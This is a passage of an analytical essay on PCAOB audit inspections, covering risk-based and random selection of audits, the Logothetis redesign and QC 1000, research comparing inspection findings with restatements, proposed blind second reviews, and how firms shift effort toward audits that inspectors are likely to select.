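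The PCAOB still selects some audits at random, but it no longer presents them as a way to measure audit quality. In its 2025 report on PwC, for example, the only purpose it gives for them is "to provide an element of unpredictability". Twelve audits may be enough for that, but they are far too few for the overall conclusion that the PCAOB wanted to draw in 2016.

### The case for concentrating on risk

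The same 2016 speech defended the focus on risk on the grounds that the PCAOB has limited resources and gets the "most bang for our buck" by sending inspectors where they are most likely to find problems. Inspections can also improve the audits they examine. If inspectors find that an auditor did not test a bank's loan losses properly, the firm may go back and do the work, which benefits the bank's investors.

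EY's 2024 figures suggest that inspectors could find fewer deficient audits if they switched to random selection. If they had chosen all 64 audits for risk, and had faulted them as often as the 48 they did choose that way, they would have faulted about 23. If they had chosen all 64 at random and faulted one in 12, they would have faulted about five. Random selection would have given a better estimate of EY's overall deficiency rate, but inspectors would have missed about 18 more deficient audits, some of which might have been audits of large companies with many shareholders.

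This argument is strong as long as the risk criteria work, as they apparently did in 2024. In 2023, if target-team audits count as risk-based, inspectors would have done about as well by selecting audits at random. The PCAOB can only find out whether its criteria worked in a given year by comparing its risk-based selections with random ones, so even a regulator that cares only about catching bad audits needs a decent number of random selections.

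Inspectors can select risky audits more often and still estimate the rate of deficiencies across all audits, provided that every audit has some chance of selection and they know that chance.

The present design measures how firms do on audits that inspectors consider risky, and reveals little about the other 95% or so of a large firm's clients. A large enough, mainly random sample would measure how often a firm's audits fail inspection, but it would miss many of the worst audits.

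### Inspecting from the firm's own risk assessment downwards

Logothetis wants to change PCAOB inspections so that they start with the firm as a whole. In April 2026 he called modernizing inspections "our No. 1 priority", according to Bloomberg Law. He explained the idea to the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group by comparing audit firms with airlines. As Ho reports, he said that the Federal Aviation Administration checks an airline's maintenance records and internal processes, rather than picking "30 or 55 airplanes" from its fleet of 1,000 and telling passengers at the door that theirs has passed.

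It would start from QC 1000, a new PCAOB quality control standard. Firms will have to design a system that addresses their own risks and re-evaluate it every year, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*. Logothetis said in April that he intended to modify the standard but keep its effective date of December 15, 2026.

Inspectors would then look at how the firm rates its clients for risk, and would challenge ratings they disagreed with. They would use the resulting ratings to choose which audits to read, and which parts of each. Logothetis gave the example of Coca-Cola, his last audit client at EY. Its riskiest area was income tax, because the company operates all over the world. He said that if inspectors reviewed the inventory instead, "it would mean nothing".

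Logothetis developed the argument in a June speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*. He described the current selections as a "non-statistical sample" from which the PCAOB draws conclusions about a firm's quality controls, with relatively little direct testing of the controls. He wants inspectors to evaluate the controls first and use audit files to corroborate what they find. The PCAOB would keep a baseline of traditional file reviews and an element of unpredictability.

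Ernst & Young suggested in its letter that evaluating a firm's quality controls might let the PCAOB rely less on inspecting individual audits. The PCAOB would then inspect audits mainly to verify that audit teams had followed the firm's methods.

Logothetis is right that the current sample provides little evidence about a whole firm. A weakness in quality control can also explain problems in many audits. He cites Marcum, where the SEC and the PCAOB alleged that growth beyond the firm's capacity led to failures in supervision, documentation and risk assessment in individual audits. Discovering that a firm has too few experienced staff for its workload would be more useful than discovering the consequences one audit at a time.

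The airline comparison has a serious weakness, though. If the FAA trusted an airline's records and they were misleading, accidents would eventually expose the mistake. Most deficient audits have no visible consequence, so the PCAOB has to read audit files to find out that a firm's well-documented quality controls don't work.

Two of Logothetis's examples illustrate this. He blames Arthur Andersen's quality controls for its failure over Enron, but Deloitte's peer review had passed those controls. PCAOB inspectors might have done better, because QC 1000 is a more demanding standard and they are not the firm's commercial rivals. In his other example, the cable company Adelphia, regulators alleged that the audit firm's system correctly flagged the audit as risky and brought in a special review partner, but that this did not lead to effective control over the outcome. An inspector who checked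 only whether the firm identified the risk and assigned a reviewer would have been satisfied.

Logothetis intends to test how the controls operate, not just how they are documented. But inspectors would still need to read some files that the firm considers safe, because the files it ranks as riskiest cannot show whether its "safe" ratings are right.

Under the new design, the deficiency rate would also become something like the share of a firm's riskiest audits that fail inspection in their riskiest area. That is worth knowing, and investors in a client like Coca-Cola may care about it most. But the rate would not be comparable with those for earlier years, and it would overlook routine work, where inspectors have regularly found deficiencies.

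The number of audits reviewed also limits what inspections can show. PCAOB staff have suggested 10 to 25 reviews for a lower-risk large firm. Even if inspectors chose the audits entirely at random and found nothing wrong, a true deficiency rate as high as 26% would remain plausible after 10 reviews, or 11% after 25. A firm judged to have good quality controls would get fewer reviews, so the PCAOB would have less evidence that its judgment was correct.

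Ernst & Young suggested in its letter that the PCAOB could summarize the kinds of deficiencies it finds across a firm's audits instead of reporting isolated instances. If the summaries left out the number of faulted audits, there would no longer be a published deficiency rate. Logothetis said in June that he did not intend to make reporting less transparent or move findings to less visible parts of the reports.

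The PCAOB has set up an Inspections Modernization Council of outside advisers to help with the redesign. According to Bramwell (2026), *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*, the PCAOB announced the plan on May 28, and the names of the 12 members appeared on July 9. Grant Thornton, which has a partner on the council, says more than 100 people applied. People from inspected firms know where inspections waste time, but the firms also benefit if inspectors find less. The council can only advise the PCAOB.

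Under any of these designs, the PCAOB could keep a fixed group of randomly selected audits, inspect them as thoroughly as the rest, and publish their results separately. It already reviews 59 such audits a year at the six largest firms. Publishing how many of the 59 it faulted would cost almost nothing and remove the confusion over target-team audits.

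## Whether inspection findings agree with other signs of a bad audit

Even a perfect sample of audits would be of little use if inspectors could not tell good audits from bad ones. One way to test inspectors' judgment is to see whether the audits they fault also look bad by other measures, such as the company later having to correct its accounts or the audit firm's own reviewers criticising the same work. Outsiders cannot run this test on individual audits because the PCAOB withholds the clients' names, but it has let a few academics use its records.

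### Aobdia's comparison

Daniel Aobdia made the fullest comparison, in *Do practitioner assessments agree with academic proxies for audit quality?* (2019). Academics who cannot see inside an audit use public figures as stand-ins for its quality. Aobdia took 15 of these proxies and checked each against two confidential datasets, one of PCAOB findings on individual audits and one of results from audit firms' internal inspections. Three proxies had a statistically significant link with both:

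- whether the company restated its accounts
- whether it reported a profit just above zero, which can mean that managers stretched the figures to avoid a loss
- the audit fee, which partly reflects how much work the auditor did

Seven more proxies were linked to only one dataset, and five to neither, so 13 of the 30 possible links were significant. Chance alone would produce one or two at the usual 5% threshold, so the inspections and the academics' proxies must be measuring some of the same things.

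An earlier draft, *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, gives an idea of how strong the links are, though it uses only the PCAOB findings and its figures may differ from the published ones. Aobdia started with 6,640 inspections of audits for fiscal years 2003 to 2012 and had the financial data he needed for 3,997 of them. The Big Four did 64% of these 3,997 audits. Inspectors faulted 27% of the 3,997, and the companies eventually restated 11% of the accounts.

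Companies restated 15% of the accounts whose audits inspectors had faulted, and 10% of the others. Converted into approximate numbers of audits, the results look like this:

| | Accounts restated | Accounts not restated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors faulted the audit** | 160 | 910 | 1,074 |
| **Inspectors did not fault it** | 290 | 2,630 | 2,923 |

The two measures disagree about some 1,200 audits. The 910 faulted audits without a restatement are not very surprising, because most accounts are right even when the audit is poor. The 290 audits in the bottom left are more awkward for the PCAOB. Inspectors looked at about 450 audits of accounts that turned out to need restating, and found nothing seriously wrong with nearly two-thirds of them. In some cases the auditor probably did everything the standards require and still missed the error. In others the inspectors may not have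 read the relevant part of the file, or may have read it and missed the problem. The data can't separate these explanations.

### How to read a weak link

The correlation between inspection findings and restatements in Aobdia's draft is only 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement, but even flawless inspections would not produce a much higher one. Suppose that 10% of accounts start out materially wrong, that good auditors miss a fifth of the errors and bad ones miss four-fifths, and that half of the published errors are ever discovered. Companies with bad auditors would then restate four times as often as other companies (4% against 1%). If 27% of audits were bad and inspectors classified every audit correctly, the correlation would still be only about 0.10.

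Companies with faulted audits restated about 1.5 times as often as companies whose audits passed. This ratio helps show whether faulted audits tend to be slightly careless or terrible, which a count of restatements could not. If the auditors who passed missed one error in five, the faulted ones missed about three in ten. If the faulted auditors had tested nothing, they would have missed every error, and the ratio would have been five.

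This assumes that the two groups of companies made errors equally often and that those errors were equally likely to surface. The ratio of 1.5 could also be the average of a mixture in which one faulted auditor in eight had tested nothing and the other seven were as good as those who passed. Inspectors also miss some bad audits, which are then counted among those that passed and narrow the gap between the groups. But if every faulted auditor had tested nothing, a ratio of 1.5 would require that more than half of those who passed had tested nothing too. The typical faulted audit in these years was therefore probably somewhat worse than the typical audit that passed, but not a sham.

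The other proxies add little. Aobdia built a statistical model to identify the faulted audits. Given one faulted audit and one that passed, the model identified the faulted one 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, using only basic facts such as the company's size and industry and whether the auditor was one of the Big Four. Adding five public proxies for audit quality raised this to 61%. Aobdia estimates that the proxies explain 6% to 15% of the findings, depending on whether the model includes the basic facts.

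He suggests two reasons for this. First, most of the proxies reflect the company's own bookkeeping as well as the auditor's work, and inspectors read only part of each file. Second, an inspection yields only a pass or fail, so an audit that barely passed counts the same as an excellent one.

Audits that inspectors faulted were more likely to include a "going concern" opinion, which auditors must give when they seriously doubt that a company will survive the next year. The warning appeared in 9% of the faulted audits and 5% of the others. Researchers had often treated it as a sign of good auditing, since the client would rather not have one. Aobdia thinks some auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer and do less work, because it makes them harder to sue. He also notes that failing companies may have such poor records that they are hard to audit. Under either explanation, the disagreement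 counts against the warning as a measure of audit quality more than against the inspections.

Because inspectors choose risky audits, Aobdia also checked whether his results were a by-product of selection. He used two categories of company that, for reasons unrelated to risk, the PCAOB was less likely to inspect, and he still found the links. He could not name the categories without revealing how the PCAOB selects audits, so outsiders cannot verify this step.

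### Agreement that inspections produce themselves

Some of the link between findings and restatements may exist because inspections cause restatements. When an auditor goes back to do a test that an inspection found missing, the test can reveal an error and lead to a restatement that would not otherwise have happened.

Inspections themselves might account for anywhere from half to all of the gap between faulted and other audits in Aobdia's draft, which is about five percentage points. Doxey and colleagues cite data from the research company Audit Analytics in which PCAOB inspections faulted 4,412 audits between 2004 and 2021 and uncovered 233 restatements, or about 5%. A narrower count by the Center for Audit Quality, published by the directors' association NACD, gives 37 serious restatements from 1,451 faulted audits at the larger US firms, or 2.5%. Neither count matches Aobdia's sample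 exactly, so the comparison is rough.

The PCAOB's reports often don't show whether an inspection caused a restatement. For example, *Inspection of BDO USA, LLP* (2019) describes two deficiencies concerning accounts that the client restated "after the primary inspection procedures", which establishes only the order of events. The inspectors did not review the extra audit work that went into the restatements.

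Inspectors may also know about trouble at a company before they open the audit file. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* used public data on the PCAOB's searches of companies' filings and found that the searches varied predictably with events that auditors had flagged. An inspector who knows that a company has just corrected its revenue will naturally look closely at how the auditor tested revenue. This is sensible, but a finding made that way is not independent confirmation that the audit was bad.

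Constance, Lennox and Li (2025), in *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and future financial reporting quality*, avoid most of this difficulty. They looked at misstatements among all of an audit firm's clients, most of whose audits inspectors had not read, in periods after the inspection report came out. Firms with more deficiencies went on to have more misstatements among their clients, and an inspector prompting one company to correct last year's accounts can't explain that pattern.

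They also found that the kind of deficiency matters. At the Big Four, only the auditor's failure to understand the client's accounting procedures or policies predicted later misstatements. At other firms, weak testing of the accounts and weak assessment of whether the client would survive predicted them too. A Big Four auditor who tested too few invoices has broken the rules, but that deficiency apparently does little to predict whether the accounts of the firm's other clients are accurate. The deficiency rate counts all deficient audits equally, so it discards the information that seems most useful for prediction.

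Public inspection reports also seem to indicate audit quality better than the peer reviews they replaced. An early version of *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, by Zhang and Gunny, compared PCAOB reports and peer reviews with restatements, going concern opinions and two signs of earnings management. The PCAOB reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but there was no evidence that the peer reviews did. The peer review result fits with Arthur Andersen's clean review a few weeks after Enron's collapse. However, Aobdia's results make going concern opinions look doubtful as a measure of audit quality.

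At small firms, inspection findings are also correlated with workload, a plausible cause of bad auditing. *Audit deficiency and auditor workload* reports that firms with heavier workloads were more likely to have a deficient audit and more likely to miss a departure from accounting rules.

Investors treat the findings as informative. *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* finds that companies sold new shares at a larger discount to the market price when their small audit firm's inspection report identified deficiencies. A PCAOB working paper, *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, finds that share prices respond to inspection results that investors can credibly connect to a particular company. These reactions are weak evidence that the findings are right, because investors may simply trust the PCAOB.

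### Restatements as a yardstick

All of this depends heavily on restatements, and they are a poor measure of auditing for reasons that have nothing to do with inspections.

A restatement requires somebody to find the error, as Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, pointed out in a speech covered in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chair Williams Criticizes Restatements as Indicator of Audit Quality*. An error that a poor auditor misses may never come to light unless the company hires a new auditor who finds it. According to MY-CPE's *PCAOB Finds Restatements Often Follow Auditor Changes*, 29% of companies that made serious restatements from 2005 to 2024 had changed auditors within the previous year, compared with 11% of other companies. If about 3% of companies restate in a given year, those figures imply a restatement rate of 7.5% after a change of auditor and 2.4% otherwise.

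The obvious explanation is that new auditors find old errors, though troubled companies may also change auditors more often. If the first explanation is right, many companies that keep the same auditor have errors that a new one would find. A low restatement rate could then mean either that auditors are careful or that companies rarely replace them.

The same problem affects trends. MY-CPE reports that serious restatements more than doubled in three years, after nearly 15 years of decline. Auditors may have become worse at preventing errors or better at finding those their predecessors missed.

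Restatements are also too rare to be much use in judging a single audit firm. A researcher would need about 1,100 audits from each firm to distinguish one whose clients restate 2% of the time from one whose clients restate 4% of the time. A firm with 20 public clients would take more than 50 years to do that many.

Companies also help decide which restatements count as serious. Audit Analytics (2020) classed about 80% of the restatements in 2019 as "revisions", which companies make in an ordinary filing without warning investors that the old accounts are unreliable. Aobdia's draft counts any restatement for accounting or fraud reasons, which helps explain why his rate is 11% when the usual rate for serious restatements is about 3%. Counting revisions gives a study more cases, but many of them involve errors that the companies considered too small to matter.

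Finally, restatements reveal little about the audit of internal controls, because a company with bad controls can still publish correct figures. The Center for Audit Quality's *What Ten Years of Restatement Trends Tell Us* found that companies that reported control weaknesses restated more often, but that the specific accounting issues they reported seldom predicted a later restatement. A lack of restatements is therefore a weak defence for an auditor who failed to test the controls.

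Doxey and colleagues prefer restatements to inspections. They argue that researchers can estimate the accuracy of audited accounts for the whole market even if they can't for a single audit, and that the rarity of restatements is a sign of good auditing, not a flaw in the measure. They would also discard any indicator of audit quality that is unrelated to accuracy. Evidence from Aobdia and from Constance and colleagues suggests that Part I.A findings are related to accuracy, but not strongly.

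*Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2020) used another sign of a bad audit, the specific audit failures alleged in SEC enforcement cases and shareholder lawsuits. According to Doxey and colleagues' summary of the results, restatements were the strongest predictor of the enforcement cases. Some of that agreement arises because restatements themselves attract regulators and lawyers. Enforcement cases and lawsuits also share the main weakness of restatements, which is that they miss errors nobody has found.

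### The firms' own reviewers

A second review of the audit file can test an inspection finding even if no error in the financial statements has surfaced. The firms' internal reviewers look for much the same things as the PCAOB's inspectors. If both groups faulted the same audits without knowing each other's conclusions, the faults would probably be real, or at least visible to any trained reader. If they often disagreed, one group would be making mistakes or the two would be applying different standards.

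No published study appears to report how often audit firms' internal reviewers and PCAOB inspectors agree about the same audit file. *The Role of Engagement Characteristics in Internal Quality Reviews and PCAOB Inspections*, by Downey, Boland and Bedard, comes closest. When a US company has a large foreign subsidiary, its auditor often asks an affiliated firm in that country to audit the subsidiary. The paper uses non-public PCAOB data to examine which of these foreign audits each group faulted.

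Internal reviewers were more likely to fault audits that earned the firm little profit, relied more on non-US staff, or were done by firms with fewer professionals. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to fault profitable audits and audits of long-standing clients. Downey and colleagues infer that the internal results reflect a shortage of resources and the PCAOB's reflect commercial incentives, such as a reluctance to upset a valuable client.

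Both could be right, since an audit can suffer from too few staff or from too much deference. But a firm's reviewers might also find it easier to criticise an unprofitable job in a small office than the work of a partner who brings in a lot of money. The study can't rule that out. It does suggest that a firm's internal ratings would not be a good substitute for outside inspection, and that plans to use those ratings to help select audits for PCAOB inspection call for caution.

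Another weakness of internal ratings is that audit teams can often predict an internal inspection and put extra effort into the audits that reviewers end up selecting, as Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*. The extra effort improves their chance of a good rating. The selected audits may be better too, and there was some evidence that the clients' accounts were. But a good rating earned this way is weak evidence of the quality of the same team's other audits.

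PCAOB findings and firms' internal inspection results are also not fully independent, because the PCAOB considers a firm's internal results when it chooses which audits to inspect. The three proxies that matched both sets of results in Aobdia's 2019 comparison therefore have slightly weaker support than two independent confirmations would provide.

### Whether two inspectors would agree

PCAOB findings are a reliable measure only if different inspection teams would judge the same audit the same way. EY has complained of inconsistency between teams, but no published study appears to have had separate teams inspect the same audits.

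Most of the available evidence comes from surveys and interviews. Aobdia's draft cites a 2013 survey by Houston and Stefaniak of 107 partners at large firms, who agreed that inspections are very detailed within the areas they cover. Small firms told Daugherty and Tervo in 2010 that inspectors had adequate technical knowledge. *PCAOB Inspections* (2019) surveyed 55 auditors and interviewed 20 between 2012 and 2017. These auditors were less comfortable with the inspectors' power, describing them as prosecution, judge and jury in one, but they also thought that inspections had improved audits, at a cost.

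Eldar Maksymov and Kimberly Westermann questioned 25 former PCAOB inspectors, whose experience ran from 2004 to 2021, according to Starling Insights' *Shortcomings in the US PCAOB's Inspection Process* (2023). A law student's summary, Loyola University Chicago's *U.S. Auditing Watchdog’s Inspections Program Needs Work*, says that the former inspectors considered the deficiencies they had personally identified to be legitimate audit failures, but criticised inspector training and called the public reports "sanitized". It also says that accounting professors have raised concerns about inconsistent standards across firms.

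Poor training could plausibly make inspectors' findings inconsistent, so this criticism deserves some weight. The inspectors' confidence in their own findings deserves less, because two inspectors could both be confident and still disagree about the same file.

Blind second reviews would measure how often that happens, and the PCAOB could do them fairly cheaply. In 2025 it faulted 39 audits at the six largest firms and passed 273. A second team could review all 39 and a random 41 of those that passed, which would add about a tenth to the year's 780 reviews. If the second team faulted four of the 41, that would imply about 27 across all 273, which is many compared with the 39 that the first teams found.

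Some details would need care:

- The second team should see the file as it stood when the first team opened it, without any documents that the auditors have added since.
- The audit team will have learned from its first interview what the inspectors were worried about. The second team could work from a recording, or both teams could attend the same interview and then separate.
- Half of the second reviews could cover the same focus areas as the first, and the other half could let the new team choose. Comparing the halves would show how much disagreement comes from reading different parts of the file.
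- The PCAOB should compare the teams' initial comment forms as well as the final findings, because internal review may iron out differences between inspectors before publication.

The results would also need careful reporting, because two teams that rarely fault anyone will agree most of the time by luck. If each faulted a random 8% of audits, they would agree on about 85%. Statisticians adjust for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

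kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two teams agreed on 90% of audits and each faulted 8%, kappa would be only about 0.3. The second team would fault three of every eight audits that the first team faulted.

Inspectors with similar training may also make the same mistakes. To check for this, the PCAOB could take copies of sound audit files, remove the record of an important test from some of them, and see which files its inspectors fault.

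## How firms respond to inspection

Firms change how they work because they know inspectors will come. They can audit more carefully, put extra effort into the files inspectors are likely to open, or cheat. Any of these will lower the deficiency rate, but only more careful auditing across the whole firm helps investors in companies whose audits inspectors never read.

### Better auditing

The obvious way to test whether inspections improve audits is to compare firms that face them with firms that do not. This is hard in the United States, where every auditor of a public company is subject to inspection. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found a comparison group abroad. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect the auditors of foreign companies registered with the SEC, but some governments do not let its inspectors in.

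Before PCAOB inspections began, Lamoreaux found no difference between auditors that inspectors could later reach and those they could not. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection gave more going concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of earnings management. This happened in countries with and without their own audit regulator, so PCAOB inspections seem to add something to local oversight. The going concern result deserves less weight than the other two, because Aobdia found such warnings more often in audits that inspectors had faulted.

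*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) studies American firms using the findings in their inspection reports. Auditors had been reporting fewer and fewer material weaknesses between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that they were missing some. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls. DeFond and Lennox compared how often inspectors faulted each firm's control audits with how often the firm gave adverse opinions on its clients' controls. They controlled for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

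Firms gave more adverse opinions after critical inspection reports. The predicted share of adverse opinions was 2.0% when the deficiency rate was low (the 10th percentile) and 5.2% when it was high (the 90th).

Precaution alone is unlikely to explain why firms gave more adverse opinions after a critical report. Clients whose accounts were misstated became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, as they should. Audit fees also rose at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, which suggests extra work, but they did not rise significantly at the smaller firms. Precautionary opinions would not have helped, because firms that gave more of them did no better at the next inspection.

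Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, asked whether investors noticed any improvement. When a company announces profits above analysts' forecasts, investors should bid up its shares more if they trust the figures. The PCAOB started with limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections in 2004, and took three years to reach all the small American firms. Gipper and colleagues could therefore compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors had not. They compared the large firms' clients with foreign companies on US exchanges that had large non-US auditors, and small firms' clients with those of other small firms inspected at a different time.

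Investors' response to earnings news grew by almost 20% at the large firms' clients. A surprise that had previously moved a share price by 1% would now move it by nearly 1.2%. The small firms' clients also saw a significant increase. Other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which took effect around the same time as the first large inspections, are unlikely to explain the result, because it was even stronger among companies exempt from the separate audit of internal controls.

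This is evidence about trust, which can rise without any change in auditing. But it fits well with the other studies, and the effect grew as inspections became more thorough.

The most direct evidence concerns what happens to a particular audit after inspectors have read it. Aobdia (2018), in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process*, used confidential PCAOB data that identified the inspected clients. For the eight largest firms, he also had the number of hours that staff at each level spent on each audit. Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018) gives the size of the effects:

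- In the year after a finding, the audit team's hours on the client rose by 9% relative to the change on uninspected audits. Partners' hours rose by 20%.
- Two years after a finding, the client was less likely to restate its accounts. The improvement was greatest when the PCAOB had also criticised the firm's quality controls.
- Auditors also spent more time on uninspected clients if inspectors had faulted another audit by the same partner or office.
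- When an audit passed inspection, its quality fell the next year, and its hours fell the year after that. Auditors who specialised in the client's industry were an exception.

The extra partner time is evidence against the complaint that findings are mostly about paperwork, since a firm would not need its most expensive people to fix paperwork. The decline in effort after a clean inspection is less welcome. Aobdia suggests that some teams relax because they are less likely to be inspected again the next year, or because they conclude that they were doing more than the standards required.

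About 72% of the inspected audits passed. If hours rose 9% on the other 28%, a drop of about 3.5% in hours on the audits that passed would cancel the gain. This calculation leaves out the benefit to uninspected clients, and Aobdia believes the overall effect of inspections is positive.

Some of the change in both directions may be regression to the mean. Inspectors are more likely to fault an audit in an unusually bad year and to pass it in an unusually good one, and in both cases the next year's audit will tend to be closer to its usual quality. Regression to the mean would not easily explain why other audits by the same partner or office received more hours.

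Among these researchers, Aobdia and Gipper were research fellows at the PCAOB, and Leuz was an adviser to it. Aobdia says the PCAOB checked his work for confidential details but could not stop him from publishing unwelcome results.

Other findings are less favourable. DeFond and Lennox cite a 2011 study by Gramling and colleagues that found no significant link between criticism of small firms' going concern work and their later going concern opinions, though inspectors rarely make that criticism. Constance and colleagues found that firms with more deficiencies later had more misstatements among their clients. These firms may have improved after inspection, but not enough to match their rivals.

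### Fixing quality controls in private

A firm has a further reason to act if inspectors criticise its quality controls, because the PCAOB publishes those criticisms only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. According to the PCAOB's *Additional Insights on the Remediation Process* (2023), the firm submits evidence of what it has done, staff evaluate it and make a recommendation, and the board decides. The firm then has 30 days to ask the SEC to review an unfavourable decision.

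Suppose inspectors criticise the way a firm tests its clients' estimates, and the firm responds with new guidance and a training course. PCAOB staff consider five questions:

- Do the steps differ from what the firm was already doing?
- Do they address the specific criticism and, where relevant, its cause?
- Are they well designed and broad enough? New guidance on inventory estimates alone would not be enough if the criticism covered all estimates.
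- Had the firm put them into practice by the end of the 12 months?
- Have they worked, or is there good reason to expect that they will?

PCAOB staff expect more from a firm when a criticism keeps coming back. They treat a criticism as persistent if it appears in two reports in a row, or regularly with gaps of one or two reports. In those cases, they may not accept training and internal messages alone as an answer. Staff also encourage firms to talk to them early, and they expect firms inspected every year to send a preliminary plan within 60 days of the report.

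A firm can receive a favourable decision before it has fixed the problem. The board asks whether the firm acted in good faith and is making reasonable progress, and staff can recommend approval even if later inspections find the same kind of deficiency. This approach makes sense because a large firm can't retrain thousands of auditors quickly, but it means that a criticism can stay secret while the weakness behind it continues to affect audits.

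Readers cannot tell from the published reports how often firms fail. The PCAOB said in 2023 that its board had made "a substantial number" of these decisions since 2013, but did not say how many had gone against the firm. Outsiders can count the criticisms the PCAOB publishes, but they do not know how many it made in total.

### What QC 1000 changes

The current quality control standards date from before the PCAOB existed. Their replacement, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. The board adopted it in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September, according to the Federal Register (2024). It was due to take effect in December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year after some firms struggled to prepare, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of Quality Control Standard* (2025). The board amended the standard in September 2026. The SEC approved the amendments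 on November 2, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026).

QC 1000 is built around each firm's assessment of its own risks. A fast-growing firm, for example, might identify a shortage of experienced managers as a risk and limit how many new clients it accepts. The current standards already require a firm to monitor its quality controls. QC 1000 adds a formal annual evaluation, and the firm must report the result to the PCAOB.

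Firms will also have to consider whether a deficiency in one audit exists in others. The September amendments limit this duty to serious cases, such as when the auditor lacked the evidence for its conclusion (PCAOB, 2026). If a team's opinion is unsupported because it accepted a client's sales report without testing it, the firm will have to consider whether other teams did the same. Aobdia's results suggest that some partners and offices already do something like this after a finding.

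The most disputed amendment removed the 2024 version's requirement that each firm with more than 100 public clients appoint at least one independent person to evaluate the firm's judgments about its own quality controls. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that firms objected to the requirement and had trouble finding qualified people. Jeffrey Mahoney, a member of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group, argued that some form of independent challenge was critical and that the PCAOB had overstated its cost.

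Logothetis, the PCAOB's chairman, replied that the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer might prefer to keep the firm happy. He has a point, but auditors are in the same position with their clients, and the usual remedy has been to supervise auditors more closely rather than do without them. Board member George Botic voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed by this one. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 public clients, and he doubted the cost would have been a serious problem for them.

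### Effort aimed at likely selections

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, so a firm can guess which files they will want. Bhaskar's *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* cites a 2013 survey by Houston and Stefaniak, in which most of the American audit partners surveyed tried to predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose. Logothetis mentioned the "army of people" that firms send to review such files, which suggests that firms act on these guesses.

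In 2013, Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, raised the concern that partners might assign staff according to the chance of inspection. She asked what would then be happening on the audits they thought inspectors would ignore.

Bhaskar tested this in a laboratory game. Each participant played an auditor with two clients, one riskier than the other, and decided over 20 rounds how much effort to spend on each and what to report. Effort was costly and limited. Some participants faced inspections, which were more likely to target the riskier client and carried penalties for too little effort.

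The threat of inspection increased effort on the riskier client but not on the safer one. Participants who faced inspections were also more likely to give the safer client a clean report despite a strong signal that its accounts were wrong. Bhaskar argues that worry about inspection drew their attention to the client most likely to get them into trouble.

Real audits show a similar pattern. Christensen, Newton and Wilkins (2024), in *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-based PCAOB Inspection Regime*, estimated how likely inspectors were to choose each audit. When the likelihood was high, auditors worked harder and reported more material weaknesses, and the client was less likely to restate its accounts later. But when auditors were most stretched, they neglected clients whose audits were less likely to be inspected. The side effects Bhaskar found also seemed to depend on tight resources, so the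 harm probably comes mainly from busy teams that have to take time from one client to give to another.

Inspection can also change how auditors divide their time within a single audit. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* describes an experiment in which 182 experienced auditors planned the hours for different accounts. They planned about seven more hours for accounts receivable when the researchers described its inspection risk as high, although the risk of an error was the same. They also moved hours away from accounts that were more likely to be wrong but less likely to be inspected.

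Some of this preparation is temporary. Aobdia and Petacchi studied firms' internal inspections and found that a team's effort returned to its pre-inspection level after the team received a good rating.

Making inspections harder to predict is the natural remedy. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) estimates that unpredictable inspections in health care could produce as much extra effort as inspecting 12% more often. If the same were true of auditing, which nobody has shown, the effect would match that of reviewing about 94 more public company audits than the 780 that PCAOB inspectors reviewed in 2025. Bhaskar warns that random selection could also make auditors more anxious and worsen their decisions if they fear inspection but cannot prepare for it.

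### How preparation biases the rate

A hypothetical example shows how a large number of reviewers could change the published rate. A firm has 100 risky clients and 900 ordinary ones. Without special preparation, 30% of the risky audits and 10% of the ordinary ones would have unsupported opinions. Inspectors review 48 risky audits and 12 chosen at random from all 1,000, and they catch every deficiency.

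Suppose the firm sends reviewers to 60 of the 100 risky audits before the partners sign, and the reviewers fix two-thirds of the deficiencies in those 60. The number of deficient risky audits falls from 30 to 18. The deficiency rate in the ordinary audits stays at 10% if the reviewers are extra staff, but might rise to 12% if they are taken from those audits.

| | No preparation | Extra staff | Staff taken from ordinary audits |
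|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient risky audits | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Deficient ordinary audits | 90 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Rate across the firm | 12.0% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Published rate | 26% | 17% | 17% |

The published rate falls by more than a third whether the firm uses extra staff or borrowed staff. With extra staff, the firm's audits improve, but only by about a tenth. With borrowed staff, they get slightly worse overall, which the published rate doesn't show.

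The timing of the review also matters. Work done before the partner signs adds to the audit itself, which benefits investors in those 60 companies. If reviewers only tidy the file after the signature, the opinion had no more support than before, so the published deficiency rate falls while the true rate stays at 12%.

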